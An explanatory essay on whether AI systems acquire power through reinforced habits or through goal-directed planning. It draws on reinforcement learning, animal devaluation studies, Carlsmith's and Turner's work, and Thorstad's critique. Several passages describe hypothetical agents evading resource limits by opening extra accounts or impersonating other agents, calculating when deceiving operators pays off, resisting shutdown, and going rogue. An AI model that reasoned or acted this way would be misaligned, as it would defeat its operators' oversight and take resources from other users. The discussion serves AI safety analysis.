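# Power acquisition by AI through learned heuristics without any goal of power

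## How training can teach a system to gain power by habit

An AI system can gain computing resources, money, access or influence because behaviour that acquired them was rewarded during training. The system need not represent power or plan to get it. For example, a software agent that runs computing jobs in a data centre reserves the machine each job needs and one spare. It keeps reserving the spare even in a data centre where machines never break down and the spare stands idle. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether this agent is seeking power, because they define seeking differently. Some require a goal and a plan, others think a dependable tendency is enough, and some expect such tendencies to grow into something like a drive.

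Power here means anything that helps many different agents reach many different objectives, such as money, computing resources, access, influence over people and continued operation. This definition follows Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy. A spare machine is a small amount of power in this sense because it can run any program. Writers disagree about the term "power-seeking". Carlsmith ties it to objectives and planning, while others use it more broadly, so the neutral phrase "gaining power" is safer where the difference doesn't matter.

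### The spare machine as a lesson from reward

The agent in the example learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Its policy is a mapping from situations to actions. Each attempt at a task is an episode. The training program scores what happened in the episode with a number, the reward, and then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations. This adjustment is called reinforcement. A habit, or learned heuristic, is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations because reward followed when the agent did so before.

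In machine learning, a reward is a number that the training program uses to change the agent, not something the agent receives and enjoys, as a dog enjoys a biscuit. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a view on which reward updates a system's parameters without thereby becoming the system's goal. On that view, showing that an agent wants X takes more evidence than showing that training rewarded it for X.

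Suppose that in training the machines fail in 30% of episodes. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a finished job and 0 for a failed one. Reserving a spare machine always prevents failure but reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that reserves the spare therefore earns 0.9 every time, while one that doesn't averages 0.7. The designers never told the agent to acquire machines, and even penalised it for doing so, but training still reinforces reserving the spare because the extra capacity raises the average reward in this environment.

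There are two quite different ways for an agent to arrive at the better choice. In model-free learning, the agent keeps one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of how well that action pays. Call the number Q. After each episode, the agent corrects the number for the action it has just taken:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that followed, and r − Q is the prediction error, the difference between that reward and the agent's stored estimate. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far a single result moves the estimate. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the first reservation raises the estimate for reserving to 0.09 and the second raises it to 0.171. After many more, it settles at 0.9. The estimate for going without rises after each success and falls after each failure, but it hovers around 0.7. Once the agent has tried both actions often enough,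 it picks the one with the higher estimate, so from then on it reserves.

In most tasks, reward arrives several steps after the action that made it possible. Model-free methods account for this delay by adding the stored value of the next situation to the immediate reward. Reserving a spare machine gives an immediate reward of −0.1 and leads to a situation worth 1, where a job is running and a spare is available. If the agent doesn't reserve one, the immediate reward is 0 and the next situation, where the job has no backup, is worth 0.7. Training has thus assigned a higher value to having the spare than to not having it, but the agent stores no reason for the difference.

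A planning agent instead uses a model of the environment that separately represents the chance p that a machine fails, the price of a spare, and the pay for a finished job. It predicts the result of each action and compares them. Going without a spare yields 1 − p on average and reserving one yields 0.9, so the planner reserves whenever p is above 0.1. At the training rate of 0.3 it reserves every time, as the model-free agent does, so someone reading a log of their training runs could not tell the two apart.

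*Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024), a primer on how animals and machines choose, explains that planning requires a search through possible sequences of actions, which takes time and soon becomes impractical to do in full. Picking the action with the highest stored number is quick, and once learning is complete it also gives the best choice, provided the world hasn't changed. In that respect, a habit of always reserving a spare isn't a defect of reasoning, because it is the right thing to do in the environment that formed it.

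### What happens when the machines stop failing

If both agents are moved to a data centre where machines never fail, and are told this, the planner sets p to 0 and compares 1 with 0.9. It therefore stops reserving before it runs its first job there.

The model-free agent cannot use the news. Its value of 0.9 for reserving the spare combines the reward for success with the deduction for the spare, and its value of 0.7 for going without combines the reward for success with the old risk of failure. As Drummond and Niv point out, an algorithm of this type does not store the parts, so it cannot replace the one that has changed. Only a new prediction error can change a value, and the agent gets none, because it reserves the spare, expects 0.9 and receives 0.9. The outdated value is the 0.7 for going without. As long as the agent never tries that option, it keeps reserving the spare out of habit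 and loses 0.1 per job.

Each time the agent tries going without a spare, it now gets a reward of 1, which raises the estimated value of that choice. Starting from 0.7, with α = 0.1, the value after n tries is 1 − 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.73 after one try and about 0.895 after ten, just below the 0.9 for reserving. The eleventh try raises it to about 0.906, and the agent then prefers to go without. How long this takes depends on how often the agent experiments. Many training methods make an agent pick a random action now and then. If an agent goes without a spare in one episode out of twenty, it needs about 220 episodes to make eleven tries.

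Developers commonly freeze a system's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they deploy it. The agent's learning rate is then effectively zero, so it would learn nothing from going without a spare, even a thousand times, and the habit would persist.

Developers usually train large language models, which have no table of Q values, by directly adjusting the probabilities of actions. An action that earned more reward than average becomes more likely. These methods also depend on experience, because they learn only from the actions the system produces. An action whose probability has fallen close to zero yields no data that could raise it again.

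In a well-known experiment, AI agents learned to control resources without being directly rewarded for it. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but neither team was rewarded for touching the objects. The hiders learned to block the entrance to their room. When the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside. Carlsmith cites the result as a rudimentary case of AI systems discovering that resources are useful, but adds that it is unclear how much planning one can ascribe to these agents. The game scores can't settle this question. Agents that foresee the ramp attack would play the same way as agents that lock up a loose ramp on sight because that routine has led to high reward, at least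 until something in the game changed.

### How psychologists tell a habit from goal-directed action

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with animals long before computer scientists did. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food might press because it wants and expects the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. Edward Thorndike held the second view. He thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, but is not part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what their actions lead to, but both theories predict that the rat will press the lever.

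An animal that presses a lever out of habit and one that presses it to get food behave differently when the food loses its value. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats one kind of food for pressing a lever and a second kind regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. After training, the experimenters conditioned half the rats to avoid the food they had pressed the lever for, and the control group to avoid the other food. In research of this type, the aversion comes from an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill after it has eaten. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but they received neither food.

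Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were of comparable strength, so a general loss of appetite or the after-effects of illness cannot explain the difference. The rats also could not have discovered at the lever that pressing now led to something nasty, because pressing led to nothing. They had to combine two facts learned on separate occasions, that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad. A simple association between the lever and pressing would not include the second fact. In this procedure, called outcome devaluation, researchers make a result worthless and check whether the behaviour that used to produce it declines.

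Later experiments found that the answer depends on how much training the rat has had. In the studies that Drummond and Niv review, rats with moderate training, for instance four daily sessions, press less after devaluation. After extensive training, for instance fifteen sessions, rats keep pressing for food that has made them ill. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, makes heavily trained rats responsive to devaluation again, while damage to the prelimbic cortex makes moderately trained rats unresponsive. Separate brain circuits thus seem to support the two kinds of control. Drummond and Niv match the responsive behaviour to planning and the unresponsive behaviour to model-free learning, a proposal that goes back to the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues.

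Moving the spare-machine agent to the reliable data centre is a devaluation test, because the agent can still reserve a spare but no longer benefits from having one. Freezing the agent's weights serves the same purpose as withholding the food, which is to ensure that behaviour during the test reflects only earlier learning.

Long practice produces habits less reliably in people than the rat studies would suggest. *Shifting the balance between goals and habits* reports five failed attempts to show that extensive training makes human behaviour inflexible, including two direct replications of the original demonstration. Repetition alone is therefore weak evidence of habit, and anyone who suspects a habit has to test for it.

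The other limit is that a failed test can have more than one explanation. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Some rats received the lithium injection straight after drinking, and others six hours later, too late to reduce the sugar's appeal. The next day, with no sugar on offer, rats from the immediate group performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. Drummond and Niv read a very similar experiment as showing a habit at the start of the chain and goal-directed action at the end. But in a second study, Balleine and colleagues let some of the sickened rats taste the sugar again, away from the lever and the chain, and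 those rats then cut back on the first action as well. A pure habit would not respond to a taste of sugar, so the rats seem to have been acting on an outdated value. Likewise, an agent that keeps reserving spares after a notice about reliable machines may be acting out of habit, or it may have failed to take in the notice, so a failed devaluation test does not by itself show that an AI system is acting out of habit.

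### Habit, intrinsic desire and means

The spare machine can stand for three different things, and much of the dispute over power-seeking comes from running them together.

The agent may gain power by habit. The start of a job triggers the reservation, without the agent using any representation of what the machine is for. Or the agent may seek power as a means. It wants the job done, predicts that a spare machine will help, and reserves one for that reason. Most arguments about dangerous AI concern this case, since they start from the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. Finally, the agent may want power for its own sake, and so aim to have machines whether or not any job needs them. Carlsmith sets this last possibility aside to concentrate on means, but notes that it might arise if having power was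 correlated with good performance in training.

The stored values in the example suggest how that could happen. Training assigned a value of 1 to running a job with a spare at hand and 0.7 to running it without one. If a system came to plan towards situations with high stored values, it would aim to have spares, with no record of why they once mattered. Shard theory, an account of how reward shapes what a system is drawn to, predicts roughly this kind of development.

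In the reliable data centre, an agent that reserves spare machines out of habit and an agent that wants machines for their own sake both keep reserving them. Machines don't fail there, so a spare no longer helps with the job, but the second agent still wants one. To distinguish the two agents, suppose instead that machines fail as they did in training, but the usual reservation command stops working and the agent learns of another command that does the same thing.

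| How the agent gains power | Machines never fail | A new command replaces the old one |
|---|---|---|
| By habit | Keeps reserving | Repeats the old command |
| For its own sake | Keeps reserving | Switches to the new command |
| As a means to finishing jobs | Stops reserving | Switches to the new command |

These are pure cases, in which the agents learn of each change and believe it. Real behaviour is often mixed. In an example from Drummond and Niv, people who have moved house can plan the new route home from work and still, deep in conversation, take the turning to their old address. Mice also mix the two kinds of control within a single task. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice with long training kept pressing a lever after the reward was devalued, while their licking and their checking for food stayed sensitive to the reward's value.

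Agents built on language models may well mix all three. Even if a model-free method trained them, they may have learned to plan internally, because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stress, model-free learning describes how training changes a network and not what the network computes afterwards. A language model also takes text as input, so a sentence saying that machines here never fail puts it in a new situation, and it may respond sensibly with no change to its weights. The same agent can still have tendencies that no such sentence would change. It might plan a job carefully, reserve a spare machine at the start because it did so in thousands of training episodes, and keep the machine afterwards because training led it to rate having machines highly.

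Research on brains suggests where in such a chain habits might occur. Drummond and Niv describe a theory by Daw and colleagues in which the habit and planning systems each estimate an action's value and the uncertainty of that estimate, and the more certain estimate determines the choice. Stored values become more certain with every repetition, while plans become less certain the further ahead they look, because errors in the model add up. Habit should therefore govern steps that an agent takes very often and long before the result. Reserving a spare machine fits that description, as does much other routine gathering of resources at the start of a task. A neural network need not divide its work as a brain does, so this remains a hypothesis for language models. If it is right, an agent's evident skill at planning the rest of a job is poor evidence that it also planned the reservation.

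## The view that power-seeking requires a goal and a plan

Many writers on AI risk think a system seeks power only when it has an objective and acquires power as part of a plan for reaching it. They would deny that an agent seeks power if it reserves spare machines purely out of habit, even though it gains power by doing so. Carlsmith developed this view in the most detail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats Carlsmith's argument as a leading formulation of the worry about AI power-seeking, but disputes one of its main supports. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in their review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describe dangerous power-seeking as something AI systems would do in pursuit of their goals.

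Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, hold that the concept of power-seeking applies only to systems that plan. They imagine two people taking a bus to the airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi. The money gives that traveller more power because the plan to reach the airport can survive the bus breaking down. A spare machine does the same for a computing job. They take planning to mean a fixed end with varying means, a phrase from William James. The habitual agent does not vary its means, since it keeps sending a command that no longer works.

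### What a system needs in order to seek power

The basic condition in Carlsmith's account is agentic planning, which means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, who knows roughly what each action would lead to and chooses actions whose results rate highly by some criterion, such as arriving by Friday. Carlsmith prefers "planning" to "trying" because people loosely say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but are less inclined to say that it is planning to.

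Strategic awareness is a further condition, which requires the model a system plans with to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

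The other conditions concern misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that the designers did not intend and that arises from a problem with the system's objectives. Suppose a trading system loses money because it wrongly expected a share price to rise. The designers did not intend the loss, but the system was pursuing the right objective badly, so its behaviour was not misaligned. The same distinction separates an employee who gives a bad presentation from one who steals from the company. According to Thorstad, Carlsmith still used this definition in 2025, while Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call a goal itself misaligned if it is undesirable from a human perspective. A system needs goals to be misaligned in either sense.

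Carlsmith defines misaligned power-seeking as "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" in ways its designers did not intend, arising from problems with its objectives. Misaligned behaviour does not always involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them in certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, yet the system has not tried to gain anything. It would be seeking power if it hacked into more computing resources to work out how to supply its favoured town, or if it resisted attempts to take the grid away from it.

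The habitual spare-machine agent meets only the condition that its designers did not intend the behaviour. It picks the highest-rated option, which resembles planning, but it rates actions rather than predicted results. It has no model of the data centre, so it cannot have strategic awareness. It has no objective that could be at fault, only a stored number that suited the data centres it trained in. It also makes no active effort, since after a failed request it makes the same request at the next job. A planner in its place would seek power in Carlsmith's sense if flawed objectives led it to take machines that the designers wanted left free.

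### Contamination and adversaries

Carlsmith limits power-seeking to systems that plan because a planner whose objectives conflict with what people want has a reason to resist their attempts to stop it, and may succeed if it is more intelligent than they are. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or to escape the clean-up. A system that does not seek power can also do great harm, but the power it already has limits that harm, and it won't fight to keep that power. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's whole future.

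Suppose the operators of a data centre limit each agent to one machine. The habitual agent's request for a spare fails, and it runs the job without one. A planner whose only goal is to finish jobs can work out that the limit makes failure more likely, and that it could get around the limit by opening a second account or making a request in another agent's name. The limit is enough to stop the habitual agent, but the operators would have to foresee every workaround the planner might find.

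Pathogens and computer viruses spread without trying to. Carlsmith concedes that they are a closer analogy to dangerous AI than contamination is, but sets them aside because they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. They still weaken the contrast, since an epidemic can spread faster than a government can contain it, even when the government fully understands it. However, they resist countermeasures differently from a planner. An ordinary computer virus follows a fixed routine, so a patch that blocks the routine works until someone writes a new virus, whereas a planner can look for a new routine itself.

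There is also a theoretical reason to distinguish planning from habit. Carlsmith accepts that one could discuss AI catastrophes without mentioning agency or objectives, but one would then need another reason to expect them. He considers instrumental convergence the strongest reason, and although he sketches a version of it without goals, he thinks the argument works best with them. It predicts that a system will seek power in a situation if it would plan towards a flawed objective there, power would serve that objective, and its model of the world allows it to recognise this. The prediction applies even if the system never met such a situation in training. A habit supports only the much weaker prediction that the agent will repeat what earned reward in situations that look similar. Anyone who uses one word for both kinds of agent risks treating evidence of habits as evidence for the stronger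 prediction.

### How close to planning is close enough

Carlsmith applies the definition more generously than its wording suggests. A system's internal processes only have to be "close enough" to consulting a model and rating the outcomes to justify the same predictions. The system need not contain an explicit formula for its objective, or maximise anything. Its objectives may change with the circumstances, it may plan only some of the time, and outsiders may find it hard to tell when it does.

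The parts of a planner need not be planners either. Carlsmith imagines several programs that together do the strategic work of a company's chief executive. One proposes plans, another predicts how each plan would affect earnings, another predicts whether a panel of people would judge the plan legal and ethical, and another divides it into tasks. None of the programs is trying to raise earnings, but together they plan strategically towards that objective.

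In a footnote about reflexes, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove, Carlsmith observes that all complex thought consists of many simpler steps, or "if-thens". Behaviour made up of instincts or heuristics may therefore still be relevantly similar to planning a trip. The similarity comes in degrees and depends on how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are.

Suppose a better-trained version of the spare-machine agent trained in many data centres, each of which posted its failure rate p, and learned to reserve a spare whenever p was above 10%. As long as a spare costs 0.1, this rule agrees with the planner's choice at every failure rate, so the agent is close enough to a planner for predicting how it will respond to a change in failure rates. If the price rises to 0.3, a job with a spare earns 0.7 and a job without one earns 1 − p on average, so the planner reserves a spare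 only if p is above 0.3. At a failure rate of 20%, the agent still reserves a spare, although the planner would not. Training at many different prices could teach the agent to allow for those too. It would then resemble a planner over a wider range of situations, but Carlsmith's standard doesn't specify when a set of rules becomes a plan.

Carlsmith discusses these in-between cases in a later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023). A system with "clean" goal-directedness keeps its goal separate from its general machinery for reaching goals, so the same machinery would serve a new goal if the goal changed. A system with "messy" goal-directedness appears to pursue a goal because of a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, each active in certain situations. People are somewhere in the middle. They can plan a task they have never done before, but they also sometimes reach into the cookie jar without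 having decided to. A trader with good instincts about bonds may beat one who reasons through every trade, but do badly with the same instincts in cryptocurrencies. Since people can seek power, Carlsmith concludes that messy goal-directedness is compatible with power-seeking. A large and flexible collection of habits might meet the definition, even though a single habit does not.

Telling whether an objective caused a behaviour is just as hard. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to distinguish unintended behaviour that comes from objectives from unintended behaviour with other causes, and he doubts that the distinction will always be deep. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected keys and ignored chests. Thorstad says that the agent had developed the goal of collecting keys, but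 a habit of picking up any key in sight would fit the same description. The behaviour was misaligned, in Carlsmith's sense, only if the agent had that goal.

Carlsmith says that he tried to build into his definitions something like the prediction that a system will seek power when power serves its objectives. This makes the prediction nearly true by definition for systems that qualify, so the uncertainty is mostly about whether trained systems qualify. He warns against showing that a system plans in some weak sense and then drawing conclusions that follow only from a stronger sense, a mistake that such a flexible standard invites.

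### A thermostat, AlphaStar and a language-model agent

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets cold. Carlsmith denies that it plans, because nothing it does is close enough to using a model of the world to pursue an outcome. If the boiler breaks, it doesn't look for another heater. He also excludes forest fires. The researcher Katja Grace often uses them as an example of something that meets many proposed definitions of agency, since they bring about a certain type of result fairly robustly. A growing fire also takes hold of more and more fuel, yet hardly anyone would say that it seeks fuel. Cases like these are a good reason to want a condition about planning.

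AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, is harder to classify. It uses complex, flexible strategies to gather resources and build up an army over a long game. In 2021 Carlsmith thought it an open question whether the system came close enough to acting in light of long-term consequences. In *Scheming AIs* he calls it plausibly goal-directed to some extent, because it adapts to certain kinds of change in ways that reliably lead to victory, but still brittle in other ways. He also warns against assuming that a difficult task, such as playing StarCraft well or burying nuts for the winter as squirrels do, requires planning ahead, because he thinks predictions of this kind about AI have a poor record. Like AlphaGo, AlphaStar lacks strategic awareness because it has no information about anything outside its game, so at most it seeks power within StarCraft.

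An agent built on a language model might request eight processors for a job that needs one. It has the knowledge that strategic awareness requires, since it can explain what more computing power would make possible. But Carlsmith also requires that a system use this knowledge in making its plans, and a written plan doesn't prove that it does. A language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their effect on any business. Similarly, if an agent writes that it wants extra processors in case some fail, it may do so because similar sentences preceded reward in training.

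Even if the agent planned the request, it may have mistakenly overestimated how much memory the job needs, just as the trading system misjudged a share price. The request counts as misaligned power-seeking only if it results from a flaw in the agent's objectives, for instance if they give weight to finishing quickly but none to the other users waiting for processors.

The agent's request for eight processors could come from habit, a mistake or a flawed objective, and its reaction to a change can help tell these apart. If it asks for only one as soon as it learns how much memory the job needs, the earlier request was probably a mistake. If it still asks for eight, in the same words as always, and does nothing when the operators refuse, habit is more likely. If it responds to the refusal by splitting its request into eight small ones, it is making something like the active effort that Carlsmith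 describes, unless training happened to reward that trick too.

### When seeking power would be rational

In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists prerequisites for an AI system to "go rogue", his term for seeking power in problematic and unintended ways, with world takeover as the extreme case. The system must be capable of agentic planning, and planning must drive its behaviour in the specific case. It must be coherent enough to carry out the plan it chose, and the plans it considers must include one for going rogue. It must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to gain the power and then use it. Finally, the system must prefer going rogue to its best alternative. That depends on how much it values the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be,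 and how satisfied it is with that alternative.

The planner limited to one machine shows how the later conditions work. It values each job at 0.9 with a spare machine and at 0.7 on average without one, so it gains 0.2 per job by getting round the limit. If finding a way round reduces its total by 5, the attempt is worthwhile only if it cares about more than 25 future jobs. Suppose it cares about 1,000. It can expect 700 if it obeys the limit, 900 if it cheats successfully, and nothing if the operators catch it at once and shut it down. Ignoring the small loss from the search, cheating is rational only if the chance of success is above 700/900, or about 78%. Any dislike of deceiving the operators would raise that threshold. The habitual agent makes no such comparison, so neither a higher risk of being caught nor a more attractive alternative would change what it does.

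This account is narrower than the 2021 report's in a way that matters for habits. The report allows that a planner may plan only some of the time, but leaves unclear whether what a capable planner does without planning counts. In the central case, the essay requires planning to drive the particular behaviour, so a language-model agent that plans its work well but reserves machines by routine doesn't qualify. The essay also requires that going rogue be rational overall, which excludes a system that has some reason to gain power but better reasons not to. Carlsmith thinks his 2021 report somewhat neglected such competing reasons.

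Habit can also keep a planner away from power. In 2021, Carlsmith raised the possibility that training might reinforce habits of thought that steer a system away from considering plans for gaining power, even while it plans towards flawed objectives in other ways. He called this "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking something it could work out from its own model.

Carlsmith offers these conditions for the most typical kind of rogue behaviour, not as a definition of all power-seeking. He again sets aside systems that value power for its own sake, because that case needs a different argument, about which motivations training produces. He thought the AI agents of early 2025 already met several of the conditions, at least weakly: they could plan, their plans drove what they did, they followed those plans through, and they aimed at outcomes. He found it harder to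 judge whether they considered going rogue or cared about a long enough future.

### Harm without power-seeking

If ten thousand agents each reserve a spare machine out of habit, other users lose ten thousand machines, just as they would if the agents had planned it. A hospital that can't get computing time is harmed equally in both cases. Yet under Carlsmith's definition, the agents may be seeking power if they planned the acquisition, but are not if they acted out of habit. The definition is also easy to abuse, because a developer could describe almost any worrying acquisition as a bad habit and deny that it was power-seeking.

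A defender of the narrow definition can answer that other terms cover harm that doesn't involve seeking power. The system that cuts off a town's electricity is harmful and misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith is willing, if necessary, to drop the term "alignment" and speak only of catastrophic behaviour, whatever its source. People can call habitual hoarding dangerous, and hold the developer responsible for it, without saying that the agents seek power. Separate terms also help in choosing a remedy, because a cap on reservations stops the habitual agents, but planners may look for a way round it.

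This answers the objection about the word "power-seeking", but it doesn't help the hospital much if companies and regulators test only for power-seeking in the narrow sense, because then no test would catch the ten thousand spare machines. The definition also matters largely because Carlsmith assumes that people can more easily contain harm when no planner is behind it. His examples are accidents such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, where the damage is obvious and almost everyone wants it to stop. A habit that gains power may be quite different, because training rewarded it, often for doing something that developers or users liked, and they may be in no hurry to end it.

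## The view that a reliable tendency to gain power is enough

The agent that reserves spare machines out of habit does seek power if it is judged only by what it does. It reliably gains machines and leaves other users without them, whatever happens inside it. Some researchers define power-seeking in roughly this way, by the results of a system's actions. They have also proved theorems suggesting that training will often produce systems that meet such a definition, whether or not those systems plan.

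### Power-seeking as a property of actions

The best-known definition of power-seeking comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Some researchers had predicted that intelligent agents would seek resources whatever their objectives, while others thought this worry projected human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues wanted a version of the prediction that they could prove. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure the power of a situation by the reward the best possible policy could collect from there, averaged over many reward functions (rules that assign a reward to each situation). An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to situations where the agent has more power.

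Under this definition, whether one action seeks more power than another doesn't depend on the agent's reasons for choosing it. Staying alive with some options open seeks more power than dying, even if the agent stays alive by accident. Reserving a spare machine seeks more power than going without one if the machine lets the agent do more and costs little. This is true whether the agent reserves it by habit, to help finish jobs or for its own sake. It is true even where machines never fail, because the spare could still run another program.

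According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how advanced AI might destroy civilisation, extra options cannot make the best attainable result worse if the old options stay available, keep their value and take no more resources to use than before. The best result may not improve either, and a learned policy may fail to use the new options at all. The habitual agent, for example, leaves its spare unused. It has gained power by Turner and colleagues' measure only because that measure assumes the agent will follow the best possible policy from then on.

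"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" shows that in many environments, especially those where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. But trained systems are rarely optimal, and a learned habit can be far from what an optimal policy would do.

### Retargetability and the four rooms

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the argument requires only a decision procedure that can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing its settings, a property the paper calls retargetability. The procedure need not be optimal. It may be a whole training run, where the setting is the reward function and the result is the trained policy's behaviour.

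Write θ for a setting and f(B | θ) for the probability that the procedure, given θ, ends in one of the outcomes in a set B. Let A be another set of outcomes, usually a smaller one. A permutation φ exchanges the labels of outcomes, for instance by swapping the rewards of two of them, and φ·θ is the setting after the swap. All the settings that one can reach from θ by such swaps form its orbit. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, for every setting θ that favours A, meaning that f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ with

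f(B | φᵢ·θ) > f(A | φᵢ·θ) for every i.

The new settings must also be permissible and all different from one another, including those that come from different starting settings. In words, every setting that favours A has n altered versions of its own that favour B. Turner and Tadepalli prove that within any orbit

(number of settings that favour B) ≥ n × (number of settings that favour A).

The proof works by counting. Each setting that favours A can be matched with n settings that favour B, and no two settings that favour A share a match, so at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

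In a simple example, a corridor forks into a left passage that leads to one room and a right passage that leads to a junction with three more. A developer puts a reward of 1 in one of the four rooms and trains a simple learner, which wanders at random until it finds the reward and then repeats the route that led to it. The learner ends up going left if the reward is in the left-hand room, and right if the developer swaps that room's reward with any other room's. The training process is therefore 3-retargetable from the left-hand room to the other three, and the learner goes right in three of the four placements.

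Going right also counts as seeking power in Turner and colleagues' sense. If every placement is equally likely, the best policy can collect an average reward of 3/4 from the junction but only 1/4 from the left passage. The learner has no concept of any of this and has stored a route, yet across the four placements it makes the same choices as a planner that knew where the reward was.

Turner and Tadepalli found the same pattern in very different procedures. In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can let a nearby ghost kill him or survive to reach an apple or a cherry. A procedure that picks the outcome with the highest utility is retargetable from death to fruit, and so is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A procedure that chooses death whatever its settings is not retargetable. They also examined a trial-and-error learner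 that picks one of five opening moves in the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge. Training is 4-retargetable from climbing down a ladder to the other four moves, so at least four times as many reward settings favour one of those moves as favour the ladder.

A learner has to find a reward before the reward can redirect it. Suppose the learner in the corridor picks a passage at random and, if it goes right, then picks a room at random. It visits each right-hand room in one attempt out of six. If it has only three attempts, and goes left when it has found nothing, it discovers a reward in a given right-hand room with probability 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%. With so few attempts, training favours left wherever the reward is. With twenty attempts, the probability is about 97%, and the three-to-one pattern returns. Turner and Tadepalli note a similar effect in the game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an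 early deep-learning method, explores too poorly to train policies that leave the first room, so changing the value of the game's items cannot produce a policy that leaves. Methods that explore better are more retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli expect the same of increasingly capable algorithms in general.

### From many placements to one trained system

Turner and Tadepalli state explicitly that retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the trained policy. The theorem is about all the placements together. Once the developer has put the reward in the left-hand room and trained the learner thoroughly, the learner goes left every time, and the other three placements don't affect it. The count of placements gives a probability only if each placement is equally likely. If developers put the reward in the left-hand room in 99 projects out of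 100, they will almost never see a learner go right.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a learner that goes right seeks options more generally. Suppose training rewarded it for reaching the middle room of the three, and someone then locks that door. The learner walks to the junction and stops in front of the locked door, even though the two rooms beside it are open. It went toward the three rooms because its old route passed that way. "Tendency" here means a pattern across possible training runs, not one system's disposition to gain power in many situations.

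Turner and Tadepalli nevertheless predict that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will, for most reward functions, train agents that seek power in the real world. Their argument includes a step they label as speculation, which is that highly capable agents may come to pursue goals they represent internally, and that different rewards would instil different goals. The prediction therefore relies on agents having goals, although the theorem does not. They also list cases where their results would not be concerning, such as when the system shares human interests or when training can redirect only its immediate actions and not the final outcomes.

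### Thorstad's critique and a partial reply

Thorstad objects to using such theorems as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. The critique addresses Turner and colleagues' original result, but Thorstad expects much of it to apply to the extensions. Even if power helps with many goals, few agents may pursue it, and those that do may not seek enough to disempower everyone else. Money would help Thorstad in many ways, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

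Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. An agent whose goal is to save the whales can also put itself in a better position to achieve that goal. These points are strong objections to a prediction of catastrophe but weaker objections to the behavioural definition, because someone can call the spare-machine habit power-seeking without expecting it to lead to world conquest.

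Thorstad's objections to the counting are more damaging. In Turner and colleagues' models, shutdown is often a single state that the agent can never leave. Thorstad imagines replacing it with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can move around, harmlessly counting sheep, but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal, so designers could remove the threat by building one. If one replies that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states no longer predicts its choices, and the argument about shutdown loses its support.

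The corridor example has the same weakness. If the left passage opened onto ten almost identical rooms, the learner would go left in 10 of 13 placements, although nothing anyone cares about would have changed. The count is informative only when the outcomes correspond to rewards that developers might use.

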